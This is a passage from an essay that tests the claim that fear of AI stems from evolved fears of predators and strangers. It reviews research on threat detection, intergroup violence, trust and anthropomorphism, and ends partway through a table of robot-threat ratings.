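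Some experiments on attention support the theory. In 2001 Öhman, Anders Flykt and Francisco Esteves showed adults grids of pictures and asked whether any picture in the grid was of a different kind from the rest. The adults found a snake or a spider among flowers or mushrooms faster than they found a flower or a mushroom among snakes or spiders. Vanessa LoBue and Judy DeLoache got a similar result in 2008 when they asked preschool children to touch a target picture in a grid of nine. The children found snakes faster than flowers, and also faster than frogs or caterpillars, so they were not just quicker to notice animals than plants. Babies aged eight to 14 months also turned to look at a snake faster than at a flower.

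But the babies did not seem to be afraid. In 2009 DeLoache and LoBue showed nine- and ten-month-old infants films of snakes and other animals, and the infants reacted no differently to the snakes. When they added voices, infants between seven and 18 months looked longer at a moving snake if the voice was frightened than if it was happy. The effect did not occur with still photographs. Infants apparently come ready to connect a moving snake with someone else's fear, as Seligman's theory requires, but they do not seem to start out afraid of snakes. In a 2019 review, LoBue and Karen Adolph argued that infants' supposed fears of spiders, heights and strangers are often not fears either.

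The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux makes a related distinction for adults. He argues that some brain circuits can detect threats and trigger defences such as freezing without the person feeling afraid. In his view, conscious fear depends on other parts of the brain that interpret what is happening. If he is right, fast detection of snakes in an experiment is not evidence of fear, let alone of a belief about what the snake will do. An expectation that AI will be hostile is even further removed from these circuits, since someone can hold it calmly.

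The evidence that people respond differently to ancient threats is also weaker than the claim's popularity suggests. Shapouri reviewed studies that compared responses to ancient threats, mostly snakes and spiders, with responses to modern ones, mostly guns. In brain scans, ancient threats produced more activity below the cortex, and modern threats produced more in the cortex. But most studies of attention and learning did not find the faster or stronger reactions to ancient threats that the theory predicts, and in some of them people reacted faster to modern threats. People also overestimated how often shocks accompanied pictures of modern threats, so the shock experiments that Haselton and Nettle describe as evidence for an inherited bias are weaker support for it.

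In a 2020 experiment that Shapouri cites, Luck, Patterson and Lipp conditioned people to fear pictures of guns, snakes and spiders by pairing them with an unpleasant event, then told them that the event would no longer follow. The conditioned fear disappeared for all three. This counts against the idea of a fear module closed to reasoning, and against using that idea to explain why people would ignore reassuring evidence about AI. However, a laboratory fear is much weaker than a phobia, and many people with phobias stay afraid of spiders they know are harmless.

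Guns are too recent to have shaped evolved fears, yet people react to them about as quickly as to snakes because they have learned what guns do. People could learn to fear AI in the same way, and then our ancestors' exposure to predators would not explain that fear.

### Attention to animals

New, Cosmides and Tooby (2007), in *Category-specific attention for animals reflects ancestral priorities, not expertise*, proposed that human vision constantly monitors animals, including other people, and that attention shifts to any animal that appears anywhere in view. This applies to prey and friends as well as to predators, so it need not involve fear.

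Researchers tested which changes people notice by showing them a photograph of a natural scene for a quarter of a second, then a blank screen, then the same photograph with one object missing. The two versions alternated until the viewer spotted the difference, which is hard because the blank screen hides the moment of change. Viewers noticed changes to people and animals faster and more often than changes to other things. According to the Center for Evolutionary Psychology's *Visual Attention*, they noticed the change to an elephant 100% of the time, to a red minivan 72% of the time and to a mug 67% of the time.

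The minivan was there to rule out experience as an explanation. City dwellers have far more practice at watching for vehicles than for elephants, and vehicles also move and kill people. Yet viewers showed no advantage for vehicles, according to *Early Attention to Animacy*, so they were not just attending to anything that might move or be dangerous. If that is correct, a delivery robot on wheels shouldn't attract this kind of attention either, however intelligent it is.

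However, this result may be due more to the photographs than to the animals. In the original study, each object appeared in a different scene, so an elephant might have been easier to spot because of where it stood. Hagen and Laeng (2016), in *The Change Detection Advantage for Animals*, removed this difference. They generated scenes of 18 to 20 animals and man-made objects on a lawn, then made a second set in which they replaced each vanishing animal with a man-made object, and vice versa, matched for size, brightness and similar features. They showed one of the two sets to each of 277 people recruited online.

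| Set of scenes | Average time to find an animal | Average time to find a man-made object |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3,176 milliseconds | 3,403 milliseconds |
| Targets swapped | 3,346 milliseconds | 3,071 milliseconds |

With the original set, people found animals about a quarter of a second faster than man-made objects. After the swap, they found man-made objects faster, by a slightly larger margin. The places that had made animals easy to find did the same for man-made objects. Hagen and Laeng had expected their controls to strengthen the animal advantage, and say that the reversal surprised them. They then edited the photographs from the 2007 study, replacing a dog with a pram and a fish with an anchor, and people again found the man-made objects faster.

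Other methods have given mixed results. *Does animacy affect visual statistical learning?* describes studies in which people busy with a task were more likely to notice something unexpected if it was an animal. *Animals Do Not Induce or Reduce Attentional Blinking* examined the brief lapse in attention that occurs after someone notices one picture in a rapid stream. Pictures of animals did not cause the lapse and were still affected by it, although people reported them more accurately.

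In *Animate monitoring is not uniform*, Loucks, Reise and colleagues (2023) had 53 people search for living and lifeless things. The participants found mammals faster than lifeless things, but were no faster at finding birds, reptiles or insects. Reptiles include snakes and crocodiles, so it would be strange for a system that evolved partly to watch for dangerous animals to give no priority to them. People may well give some animals priority, but the results depend too much on the task and the animal to show that people are alert to living things in general, and extending the claim to machines would be a further leap.

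### Agents that may not be there

In *Faces in the Clouds* (1993), the anthropologist Stewart Guthrie argued that people see humans or animals in ambiguous things because, as with a smoke detector, a false alarm usually does less harm than a missed detection. He thought that religion originated in this habit. In 2000 the psychologist Justin Barrett named the supposed mechanism the "hyperactive agency detection device", though later writers often use "hypersensitive" instead. It is supposed to make people think an agent is responsible when they notice something with no obvious cause, such as a rustle in the grass or a pattern that looks too neat to be an accident.

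Agent detection is the mechanism most important to an evolutionary explanation of AI fear, because it doesn't require a body or anything visible. A chatbot's eerie answer could in principle trigger it. But an agent isn't necessarily an enemy. For example, a person who hears a noise in the kitchen may conclude that her husband is home.

The theory also predicts that a mechanism that evolved to detect predators should become more sensitive when people feel threatened, but this prediction has not held up well. Maij and colleagues reported in 2019 that threatening situations did not make people detect more agents. Nor did hints of an unseen agent affect people's guesses in the Zurich experiment. Neither result refutes the theory, since laboratory threats are mild and people may be so ready to detect agents that a little fear adds nothing. But the theory's connection to predators depends on the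 link between danger and agency detection, and so far the main support for that link is the argument that it would have been useful.

Experiments on chasing give clearer results. In *The Wolfpack Effect* (2010), Tao Gao, Gregory McCarthy and Brian Scholl showed people dart-shaped figures that wandered around a screen at random while always pointing at a particular disc. The darts seemed to be hunting the disc as a pack, although they were not following it. When people controlled the disc, they tended to keep it away from areas where the darts pointed at it, but not from areas where the darts were turned sideways. In related work by Gao, Scholl and a colleague, one disc pursued another among several that moved at random. People spotted the pursuer easily when it headed almost straight for its target, but much less often as its course became more indirect.

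People in these experiments get an impression of pursuit from how two shapes move relative to each other, or from one shape's direction relative to another's position. The shapes have no fur or teeth, which suggests that machines could also give this impression. People get it even when they know that they are looking at shapes on a screen. Someone can steer away from a dart on the screen without believing that it wants to catch her, so even this effect, which closely resembles a response to predators, is not an expectation of hostility.

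### The cues that machines present

The most dependable cue is looming, when something rapidly grows larger in view because it is about to arrive. *Evolutionary and Ecological Functions of Dynamic Perceptions of Looming Danger* cites research on looming in locusts, crabs, chickens, monkeys and human infants. According to Nautilus, nobody learns to flinch at an oncoming basketball. Eyes probably matter too, because a predator usually looks at what it is about to attack. The darts in the wolfpack experiment may have been effective because they seemed to be looking at the disc.

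A chatbot and a mobile robot differ greatly in how many of these cues they present. The last two columns of this table are based on what the machines do, not on experiments on how people react to them.

| Cue | Response | Chatbot | Mobile robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looming | Flinching or ducking | None | Present if it approaches quickly |
| Pursuit, or turning to face someone | Impression of being hunted | None | Present if it follows people |
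| Eyes | Impression of being watched | Only if its designers add a face | Cameras or a face, on some models |
| Animal shape and movement | Attention, and readiness to learn fear | None | Strong on four legs, weak on wheels |
| An event with no obvious cause | Suspicion that an agent is responsible | An unexpected reply | An unexpected movement |

Suppose a four-legged robot trots across a car park towards a man who has never seen one. It looms as it approaches, faces him, moves like a dog and may follow him if he walks away. An evolved wariness of predators could help explain why he steps back. But he would probably do the same if the robot had no intelligence and a child were steering it by remote control. He is reacting to how the machine moves, so his reaction would be a poor guide to whether he fears AI.

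A chatbot may be far more capable than a robot dog, but it appears on a screen and usually waits for someone to type. The people who worry most about advanced AI are thinking of software in distant data centres, which gives them nothing to flinch at. If their fear came mainly from a defence against predators, a robot dog should worry them more than a much more intelligent program without a body.

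Defenders of the evolutionary argument could answer that people fear software because they imagine it with a body. The killer machines in the *Terminator* films have glowing red eyes and pursue their victims relentlessly, so they present nearly every cue in the table. A viewer prepared to fear pursuers might learn to fear robots from such a film and then extend the fear to anything called AI. This is possible, and the monkeys that learned from videotapes show that a frightening film can teach a fear. But the monkeys learned to fear what they saw on the screen. To extend the fear from a metal skeleton to a language model, a person also needs the idea that both are "AI", which comes from culture rather than from any cue predators gave.

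Predators are also a poor explanation for why people would expect hostility in particular. A leopard that eats a person wants a meal and has no quarrel with them, so it is not hostile in the strict sense. If predators left people with any expectation about powerful agents, it should be that such agents will use people for their own purposes. That is closer to Bostrom's indifferent AI than to the vengeful one in *The Terminator*.

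The history of predation could explain why people jump when a robot lunges, and perhaps why they find a robot that follows them disturbing. It explains little about why anyone would expect software to be hostile. A chatbot interacts with people through language, which predators did not use with their prey. If people's suspicion of a chatbot's words does have ancient origins, it more likely evolved for dealing with other people.

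## Strangers, rival groups and territory

Other people could threaten human ancestors in ways that a leopard could not, by planning attacks, lying about their intentions and coming back for revenge. According to the second premise of the evolutionary argument, selection therefore made people treat unfamiliar agents as dangerous. This wariness might be fixed, so that anyone strange alarms them, or conditional, so that a stranger alarms them mainly when he seems to be a competitor, has allies nearby or looks stronger than they are.

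If fear of outsiders is fixed, people should see any new kind of mind as dangerous. If the fear is conditional, their reaction to AI should depend on what they think it wants and what it can do. Research on chimpanzees and foragers, and laboratory studies of strangers, mostly support the conditional explanation.

### From territory to wariness

The usual explanation of why outsiders were dangerous begins with food. Chimpanzee communities defend areas of forest, and a community can gain by taking land from its neighbours because a larger area contains more fruit, which helps mothers raise more young. In 2010 John Mitani and colleagues reported that the Ngogo community in Uganda enlarged its territory by about 22% after a decade of killing members of neighbouring communities.

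Competition for land explains the killing only when combined with an imbalance of numbers, because fighting is dangerous for the attackers too. Chimpanzees split into parties that change through the day, so a group of males may come across a neighbour who is alone. Suppose each attacker gains 2 units from removing a rival and loses 100 if he is seriously injured. In an even fight with a 20% chance of serious injury, he would lose 20 units on average to gain 2, so he should stay away. If eight males attack one and each attacker's risk falls to 0.5%, he loses only half a unit on average for the same gain.

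The anthropologist Richard Wrangham developed this reasoning in 1999 as the imbalance-of-power hypothesis, which proposes that groups kill their neighbours when they already compete with them and can attack at little risk to themselves. If human ancestors competed and scattered to find food in the same way, they would have had similar reasons to raid.

Raids would in turn favour wariness in potential victims. Someone gathering food alone near a border has much to lose if the voices she hears belong to raiders, and little to lose by leaving. By the smoke detector principle, she should leave even if the voices are probably harmless. Someone who hears the same voices at home, among twenty companions, is in less danger and would give up food and land by running. The territorial explanation therefore predicts that the same person will avoid strangers when alone near a border but confront them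 when at home in a group.

### Killings between chimpanzee communities

*Lethal aggression in Pan is better explained by adaptive strategies* (Wilson, Boesch and colleagues, 2014) is the best test of this explanation in chimpanzees. It combined records from 18 communities, watched for a total of 426 years. Researchers saw 58 of the 152 killings in these records, inferred 41 and suspected the other 53. In 62 of the 99 killings seen or inferred, the victim came from a different community than the attackers.

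The attackers almost always had an advantage. In the 30 attacks between communities for which researchers knew the numbers on both sides, the attackers outnumbered the defenders by a median of eight to one. Most attacking parties contained many males, and these parties often met a mother with an infant and no male to defend her. Sometimes the attackers took the infant but left the mother alive, although they seemed able to kill her too.

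More than a third of the killings happened within a community, but chimpanzees spend every day with their own community and rarely meet another. At Kanyawara, also in Uganda, they met outsiders on only 1.9% of the days when researchers followed them. If that rate were typical, a day of contact with outsiders would be roughly 90 times as dangerous as a day of contact with their own community. Even so, the 62 killings between communities work out to only about one for every seven years that researchers watched a community.

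Some anthropologists had blamed violence among chimpanzees on people, who cleared the forest and gave the animals food to fight over. Wilson and colleagues found that the number of adult males and the density of the population were much better predictors of killing than feeding by people, human disturbance or the size of the protected area. The highest rate of killing was at Ngogo, where people had never fed the chimpanzees and had disturbed the forest relatively little. There were no killings at Bossou, the site people had altered most.

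These results depend partly on which data the researchers included. Only density still had a clear effect when they left out Ngogo, and only the number of males did when they added the suspected killings or the bonobo data. Critics in ProSocial World's *Chimpanzee violence explained* also reject the conclusion, arguing that chimpanzees adapt to local habitat destruction, crops and poaching, each with its own long history. A general disturbance score could miss such effects, but the critics would still have to explain why attackers so often waited until they had a large advantage.

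Rates of killing varied widely between populations, and a researcher quoted in the University of Michigan release *Natural born killers* (2014) concluded from this that killing is "not inevitable" even in chimpanzees. Bonobos are an even clearer case, with only one suspected killing in 92 years of observation across four communities. Two of those communities lived at high densities, so crowding is not enough to cause lethal attacks. Wilson and colleagues suggest that bonobos' food supply lets them spend more time together, which leaves fewer isolated individuals to attack.

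In an earlier experiment in 2001, Wilson, Marc Hauser and Wrangham played the recorded call of a single unfamiliar male to chimpanzees at Kanyawara. Parties with three or more males usually called back loudly and approached the loudspeaker together. Smaller parties mostly stayed silent and were less likely to approach. The caller was a stranger to all of them, so his unfamiliarity can't explain why larger and smaller parties reacted differently.

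### How dangerous were other groups of people?

Chimpanzees are a doubtful guide to human ancestors because bonobos are just as closely related to people. Researchers have therefore looked for direct evidence about human foragers, and they disagree sharply about what it shows.

In *Did Warfare Among Ancestral Hunter-Gatherers Affect the Evolution of Human Social Behaviors?*, Bowles (2009) used archaeological and ethnographic records to estimate that conflicts between groups caused an average of about 14% of forager deaths. He put such figures into a model of evolution and concluded that these conflicts could have favoured people who made sacrifices for their own group.

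In *Lethal Aggression in Mobile Forager Bands*, Fry and Söderberg (2013) examined what kinds of killing occurred among foragers. They selected 21 mobile forager societies from a standard cross-cultural sample and recorded every killing that the main early ethnographies described. Almost half of the 148 lethal events came from one society, the Tiwi of Australia.

| | All 21 societies | Tiwi | Other 20 societies |
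|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal events | 148 | 69 | 79 |
| One killer and one victim, where the numbers were clear | 55% | 44% | 64% |
| Disputes between people of different groups | 50 (34%) | 38 (55%) | 12 (15%) |

Many of the killings that Fry and Söderberg studied arose from insults, stolen honey or quarrels over a particular woman. Others were revenge, often against the specific person who had killed a relative. Three of the societies had no recorded killings. The researchers concluded that most of the lethal events were homicides, a few were feuds and only a minority were war. They argue that mobile foragers have little reason to fight wars because they own little worth looting, have relatives in several bands and can settle a quarrel by moving away.

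Bowles (2013), in *Comment on Fry and Soderberg*, replied that they had answered a different question. He had estimated what share of all deaths resulted from conflict between groups, whereas they had counted what share of killings did. A society could have many murders among its own members and still lose enough people to its neighbours to affect evolution. He also argued that motives are irrelevant to selection. If several members of one group kill a member of another, the evolutionary outcome is the same whether they wanted his land or were avenging a cousin.

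The difference in measures does not fully explain why the figures differ. If conflict between groups caused 14% of all deaths but only 15% of killings, then killings would account for about 93% of all deaths, assuming one death per event. No plausible society is that violent. Even with the 34% figure, which includes the Tiwi, killings would account for about 40% of deaths. The two sides must therefore also have studied different societies or defined groups differently.

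Bowles gives several reasons to think that the 21 societies were unusually peaceful. The sample leaves out settled foragers, such as the fishing peoples of British Columbia, who fought a great deal. All 21 societies lived, at least formally, under states that tried to stop them fighting. The climate was also unusually stable in the 19th and 20th centuries. In the last ice age, climate swings often drove people into the territory of groups with whom they had no established ways of keeping the peace. Bowles adds that Fry and Söderberg overlooked four killings by one Andaman Island tribe of members of other tribes. Fry and Söderberg had objected that some of the deaths he had counted involved people who were not foragers. Removing the two estimates affected lowered his average only from 14% to 13%.

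He also doubts that small, egalitarian bands with shifting membership are too loosely organised to fight. Modern urban gangs share many of these features, and their members still cooperate to kill rivals.

Conflict between groups was probably deadly enough, in enough places, for selection to favour some defence against it. But unfamiliarity may not have been the best sign of danger. In 85% of the lethal events that Fry and Söderberg recorded, the killers and victims belonged to the same society, and 36% of the events took place within a single band. A forager who was wary only of strangers would have overlooked many of the people most likely to kill him.

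Foragers spent most of their time with people they knew, so each meeting with a stranger could still have been more dangerous than one with someone they knew, as with the chimpanzees. But neither side in the dispute counted peaceful meetings, so their figures don't show how likely a meeting with a stranger was to turn violent.

### Learned fear of outgroup faces

Psychologists have tested whether people react to members of other groups as they do to snakes. As in the experiments with pictures of snakes and guns, participants first learn to associate a picture with something unpleasant, here a mild electric shock. The experimenter then keeps showing the picture without the shock, and the learned response normally fades, a process called extinction.

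In *The Role of Social Groups in the Persistence of Learned Fear*, Olsson, Ebert and colleagues (2005) showed 73 Black and White Americans the faces of two Black men and two White men, all with neutral expressions. They paired one face of each race with shocks, and participants learned to fear both of these faces. After the shocks stopped, participants' fear response to the face of their own race disappeared, but their response to the face of the other race persisted. Black and White participants showed the same pattern. In a separate experiment, learned fear of snakes and spiders also outlasted learned fear of birds and butterflies.

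The territorial explanation implies that this effect should be stronger for male faces, because men did most of the raiding. *Fear Extinction to an Out-Group Face* (Navarrete, Olsson and colleagues, 2009) tested this with 167 people, half of whom saw only male faces and half only female ones. The learned fear persisted for men of the other race but not for women. This fits a history of male raiding, although the researchers point out that men's faces may simply look angrier.

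Evolution cannot have prepared people to fear race itself. Olsson and colleagues explain that human populations came to look different because they lived far apart, so ancestral Europeans and Africans had no opportunity to evolve a fear of each other. They suggest that people may be more generally ready to fear those who seem not to belong to their group, or may have absorbed their society's prejudices. Participants' measured attitudes to race did not predict the effect, which counts somewhat against prejudice as the cause. The effect was weaker in participants who had dated more people of the other race, and in the second experiment fear was also less persistent in people with more contact across groups. However, people with less fear may be more likely to seek such contact.

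Later experiments gave mixed results. Mallan, Sax and Lipp (2009), in *Verbal instruction abolishes fear conditioned to racial out-group faces*, found the same persistence with another racial outgroup, but verbal instruction removed it. Golkar, Björnstjerna and Olsson (2015), in *Learned fear to social out-group members are determined by ethnicity*, measured learned fear in 38 White Swedes by how strongly they blinked at a sudden noise. The fear persisted for Black faces but not for Middle Eastern ones. Among the 16 people in the Middle Eastern condition who described their upbringing, fear persisted only in the eight who had grown up in an ethnically uniform environment, but these groups are too small to support a firm conclusion.

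In *Acute stress reduces out-group related safety signaling during fear reinstatement in women*, Merz, Eichholtz and Wolf (2020) tested 51 German women with Moroccan faces and found that learned fear did persist. They note that people may learn more strongly and lastingly about anything unfamiliar, which would explain the result without an evolved fear of rivals. But Golkar and colleagues cite work that found a similar bias when groups differed only in "minimal", temporary ways, so people there may be responding to the idea of another group rather than to an unfamiliar face.

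These experiments support a fear of strangers less than they appear to, because the fear began with a shock. They suggest that people take longer to get over a bad experience with an outsider, not that they expect one. Navarrete and colleagues also showed each face only six times after the shocks had stopped, so they could not tell whether the fear would survive many harmless encounters. Verbal instruction could abolish the fear, so it does not seem to be the kind that persists "whatever the evidence".

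### Darkness, reputation and disease

*Impressions of Danger Influence Impressions of People* (Schaller, Faulkner and colleagues, 2004) reviews the finding that some Canadians trusted Iraqis less in the dark, along with several others. In another study, people sitting in dim light or near-total darkness looked at photographs of young Black men. Darkness strengthened stereotypes about danger, such as "criminal", but only in people who saw the world as dangerous. It did not strengthen other insulting stereotypes, such as "lazy".

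Some of the effects were stronger in men, as the territorial explanation predicts if men were more likely to encounter rival groups. If the effects depended only on physical vulnerability, they would be expected to be stronger in women, who are smaller on average. However, not every study found the difference, and it takes a large sample to establish an effect that appears only in some people under some conditions.

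Iraqis were unfamiliar to these Canadians, but they also already had a reputation for hostility. In a version of the film-clip experiment, frightened White Americans saw more anger in Arab faces only if they already held negative stereotypes of Arabs. If unfamiliarity alone had caused the reaction, it should not have depended on those stereotypes. Evolution might explain why fear makes people more suspicious, but people seem to learn whom to suspect from their own society.

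Unfamiliarity may matter more for disease. Schaller and Neuberg, in *Danger, Disease, and the Nature of Prejudice(s)*, distinguish fear of violence, which people direct at rival groups, from disgust at people who might be infectious. In research that Schaller and colleagues describe, people who worried about disease were more opposed to immigrants from places that seemed foreign, but not to immigrants from familiar places. People can react this way without seeing a stranger as an enemy, and the reaction would be an odd basis for expecting hostility from software.

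### Tolerance, trade and trust

Peaceful contact between groups is common among bonobos, although it should be difficult if strangers were dangerous by default. In 2023 Liran Samuni and Martin Surbeck reported that bonobos from two groups in the Democratic Republic of Congo groomed members of the other group, shared food with them and formed alliances with them. They sometimes did favours without an immediate return, and they tended to form ties with cooperative outsiders. This shows that apes from different groups need not be enemies, but the two groups met often, so it does not show how bonobos treat complete strangers.

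People also live peacefully with their neighbours most of the time. Weiler (2014), in *Tribal violence comes naturally to chimpanzees*, quotes the primatologist Frans de Waal, who observes that people marry their neighbours, hold parties with them and trade with them. Foragers often let outsiders use their land if they ask permission. The anthropologist Polly Wiessner described a system of gifts among the !Kung of the Kalahari, who kept exchange partners in distant camps and could visit them when food or water ran short at home. An ancestor who fled from every stranger would have missed the chance to gain such partners, as well as spouses and allies. A false alarm about a stranger could therefore do more harm than one about a predator, which would have led only to a short run.

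People prefer their own group, but they can help its members first without fearing outsiders or wishing them harm. The psychologist Marilynn Brewer distinguished this preference from hostility in 1999, using a survey of 30 ethnic groups in East Africa she had conducted with Donald Campbell. Almost every group rated itself above the others on traits such as honesty, but the groups that rated themselves highest did not keep a greater distance from outsiders. Brewer thought that preference for one's own group could still become hostility when groups competed for scarce resources or power.

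Experiments with money test how people treat strangers they know nothing about. In the trust game that Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe introduced in 1995, a player could send some or all of $10 to an anonymous stranger. The experimenters tripled the money, and the stranger could return part of it or keep it all. A player who assumed the worst would send nothing, but 30 of the 32 players sent something, and they sent a little over $5 on average. Noel Johnson and Alexandra Mislin later combined results from 162 versions of the game, with more than 23,000 participants, and found that people typically sent about half of what they had.

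Detlef Fetchenhauer and David Dunning found that players underestimated how many strangers would repay them but often trusted them anyway. Their undue pessimism partly supports the evolutionary argument. But the smoke detector principle predicts that people will act more cautiously than their beliefs justify, and these players acted less cautiously.

People also tend to believe what strangers tell them. The communication researcher Timothy Levine argues that people assume honesty until something makes them suspicious, such as an obvious motive to lie. In many experiments where half the statements are lies, participants judge more than half to be true. Levine thinks this assumption usually works well because most of what people say is honest. If people listen to a chatbot as they would to a person, they will probably begin by believing it.

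Students in a laboratory trust game risk a few dollars and nobody is going to attack them, while chimpanzees at a border face rivals who might kill them for land. The students' generosity is good evidence that an unknown person does not automatically cause alarm, but it is poor evidence of how people would react to armed men at the edge of a camp.

### Why the conditional version fits better

A fixed fear of the unfamiliar can explain a few of these findings. People find it harder to stop fearing some outgroup faces once those faces have been paired with a shock, and worries about disease make people less welcoming to immigrants who seem foreign. But a fixed fear does not easily explain why the chimpanzees approached a stranger's voice when they had enough males, why the players sent half their money to people they could not see, or why foragers made and kept friends in distant camps.

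Both sets of findings fit the idea that wariness of strangers is conditional, if it also allows for learning. People would be ready to become wary, but how wary they became would depend on competition, numbers, power and reputation. Friendly contact or reliable information would often calm them. This flexibility makes the idea easier to defend, because almost any reaction to a stranger can seem to fit it afterwards. Researchers can test it only if they say beforehand which conditions should matter, as they did with the number of males in a party.

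The economist Robin Hanson attributes much of the fear of AI to "othering". But even if people do see robots or chatbots as an outgroup, the conditional version predicts that they will fear some more than others. A powerful system that exists in thousands of copies and seems to compete with people for work or electricity should cause much more alarm than a clumsy and obviously harmless robot, which should cause little, however strange it is. This supports the suggestion in the Quillette essay that people fear "strong" AI because it would be a formidable stranger.

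Fear of AI is also harder to dismiss if it depends on competition and power, because the fearful person is then responding, perhaps badly, to whether an AI system competes with people or has power over them. A fear of everything unfamiliar would be almost no evidence about AI, since it would arise whether or not AI was dangerous.

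## How people come to see a machine as an agent

People's wariness of strangers seems to depend on what the strangers want and can do, so it can extend to AI only if people think that AI wants things. The third premise of the evolutionary argument is that people see AI as an unfamiliar agent like those that endangered their ancestors. This is partly right, because people readily attribute minds to machines, although not to every machine or all the time. But people often trust a machine more when they see a mind in it, which is a problem for the evolutionary argument.

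### Who sees a mind, and when

A man who swears at a jammed printer is briefly treating it as if it had jammed on purpose. Psychologists call this anthropomorphism, which means attributing human thoughts, feelings or motives to something nonhuman. *Social Cognition Unbound* (Waytz, Epley and Cacioppo, 2010) gives wrathful gods, fickle computers and selfish genes as examples.

In 2007 Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo proposed that three factors determine how much people anthropomorphise. The first is how easily a thing makes people think of human minds. People know more about being human than about being anything else, so they use that knowledge to interpret other things, especially things that look or sound human. Chicago Booth's *Are You Looking at Me* reports that eyes or a voice can be enough. The second is the desire to understand and control one's surroundings, which *Making Meaning by Seeing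 Human* calls "effectance motivation". Someone with a faulty printer can't see what is wrong inside it but knows what moods are like, and a mood would explain why it jams on some days and not on others. The third is the desire for company, which gives a lonely person more reason to see a companion in a pet or a machine.

The theory therefore predicts that the same machine will seem to have a mind to some people but not to others. Its proposers tested this with animals. Lonely people were more likely to attribute human traits to pets they knew well, and people with a strong need for control were more likely to attribute them to animals that behaved unpredictably. The theory also implies that a chatbot should seem to have more of a mind than a chess program that beats every human player, because the chatbot talks like a person and can keep someone company at any hour.

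Only the need for control is obviously connected with danger, since predicting something matters more when it could cause harm. A lonely person who sees a mind in a chatbot because she wants company is not on guard against an enemy, so the habit of seeing minds in machines can't be only a defence.

People can also treat a machine as an agent without believing it is one. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* describes the theory, known as "Computers Are Social Actors", that people automatically apply social habits to computers. In an experiment from the 1990s, Clifford Nass and colleagues found that people rated a computer's performance more favourably when they answered questions about it on that computer than when they used a different one. They were apparently being polite, though few can have believed the computer would mind criticism.

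Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming reported in 2024 that about two thirds of the 300 Americans they surveyed thought ChatGPT might have at least some subjective experience. Those who used it more often attributed more experience to it, so familiarity does not seem to make people see a chatbot as just a tool. The survey can't show which came first, because people who see a mind in ChatGPT may also enjoy using it more.

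### Minds that act and minds that feel

In 2007 Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner asked people to compare the mental capacities of characters including a baby, a dog, God and a robot. The answers fell along two dimensions. "Agency" was the capacity to plan, exercise self-control and act, and "experience" was the capacity to feel things such as hunger, pain and fear. People thought adult humans had plenty of both. They thought a baby had experience but little agency, and God the reverse. They thought the robot had some agency and almost no experience.

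An enemy needs agency, because it has to plan and carry out an attack. It is less clear whether it needs experience. People usually imagine enemies as angry, but a military computer could plan to exterminate humanity without feeling anything. If machines disturb people because they seem like potential enemies, a machine that plans for itself should be at least as disturbing as one that feels.

In *Feeling robots and human zombies*, Gray and Wegner (2012) studied the "uncanny valley", the roboticist Masahiro Mori's idea that people like robots more as they become more humanlike, until the robots look almost human and become unnerving. In one experiment, 120 people watched a 12-second film of a robot called Kaspar. Some saw its lifelike face, and others saw only the wiring and electrical parts at the back. On a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"), unease averaged 1.77 for the face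 and 1.32 for the wiring, so neither group was very uneasy. People who saw the face thought the robot more capable of feeling but no more capable of planning. The more capable of feeling people thought it was, the more uneasy they were, but how capable of planning they thought it was made no detectable difference.

Another experiment removed the face altogether. Gray and Wegner gave 45 people one of three descriptions of a supercomputer.

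| Description of the computer | Average unease (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Like a normal computer, but much more powerful | 1.22 |
| Plans ahead, controls itself and acts independently | 1.36 |
| Feels some form of hunger, fear and other emotions | 3.27 |

The independent computer could presumably do more harm than the hungry one, yet it hardly bothered anyone. In a final experiment, people found a man more unnerving if he was described as unable to feel pain, pleasure or fear than if he was described as normal or unable to make plans. Gray and Wegner concluded that people are disturbed when a human seems to lack feelings or a machine seems to have them, because both violate their expectations. A man without feelings might also seem dangerous, as a psychopath does, but danger does not easily explain why the hungry computer disturbed people.

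The samples were small and mostly young, and later work complicates the result. Appel, Izydorczyk and colleagues (2020) described robots to people online and found that robots with feelings were the eeriest, but that robots able to plan and control themselves were eerier than robots that were only tools. Agency may therefore cause some unease too. People may also feel uneasy about things that don't seem to have a mind, and Gray and Wegner acknowledge that monkeys show an uncanny valley too. Diel and MacDorman (2021), in *Creepy cats and strange high houses*, tested nine kinds of theory against 136 people's ratings of ten kinds of stimuli. Their results favoured an explanation based on how people perceive the arrangement of a thing's parts, which can apply to a house that looks wrong but doesn't seem to have a mind.

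Feeling uneasy about a machine is also different from considering it a threat. In four preregistered experiments with 2,702 participants, *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* compared reactions to an AI described as autonomous (governing itself), sentient (able to sense and feel), both or neither. Sentience did more to make people see a mind in the AI and care about the moral treatment of AI. Autonomy did more to make them see AI as a threat, while the effect of sentience on perceived threat was inconsistent.

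People seem to find a machine creepy when it feels and threatening when it acts on its own. The sense of threat fits the evolutionary argument, since a rival who makes his own decisions is more dangerous than a tool. But someone with no ancestral fears would also have reason to feel threatened, because a machine that governs itself is harder to stop. Autonomy did not increase participants' support for regulating AI, so the additional threat may not have worried them much. Participants read about an imaginary AI instead of talking to a real one.

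### Competitors and allies

The psychologist Susan Fiske and her colleagues have long argued that people judge others mainly on warmth (whether they mean well) and competence (whether they can do what they intend). A cold person is a dangerous enemy if competent, but only a nuisance if incompetent.

In 2023 Kevin McKee, Xuechunzi Bai and Susan Fiske reported that people judge AI systems by warmth and competence, as they judge other people. Participants thought a system was warmer when its interests matched those of people, and more competent when it worked without human direction. These judgements also predicted whether participants would cooperate with an AI in a game where either player could gain by betraying the other. This is good evidence that people treat AI systems somewhat as they treat other agents, but it does little to show that they expect hostility by default, because perceived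 warmth depended on whose interests the system served.

Experiments on robots as an outgroup have found similar results. In *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat*, Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues (2016) showed 311 Americans a four-minute documentary-style video about a new generation of robots. It included an interview with either an android whose hair, skin and clothes copied its engineer's appearance or NAO, a humanoid robot that nobody would mistake for a person. Some viewers learned that the new robots could lift weights and play tennis and chess, while others learned that the robots did these things better than humans.

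Viewers then rated how much they saw robots in general as a threat, on two scales from 1 to 7. One scale covered threats to jobs, resources and safety. The other covered threats to human identity, and included the statement that advances in robotics challenge what it means to be human.

| Robot in the interview | Information about ability | Threat to jobs, resources and safety | Threat to human identity |
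|---|---|---|---|
| Android | Outperforms humans | 4.88 | 4.56 |
| Android | No comparison with humans | 4.33 | 3.87 |
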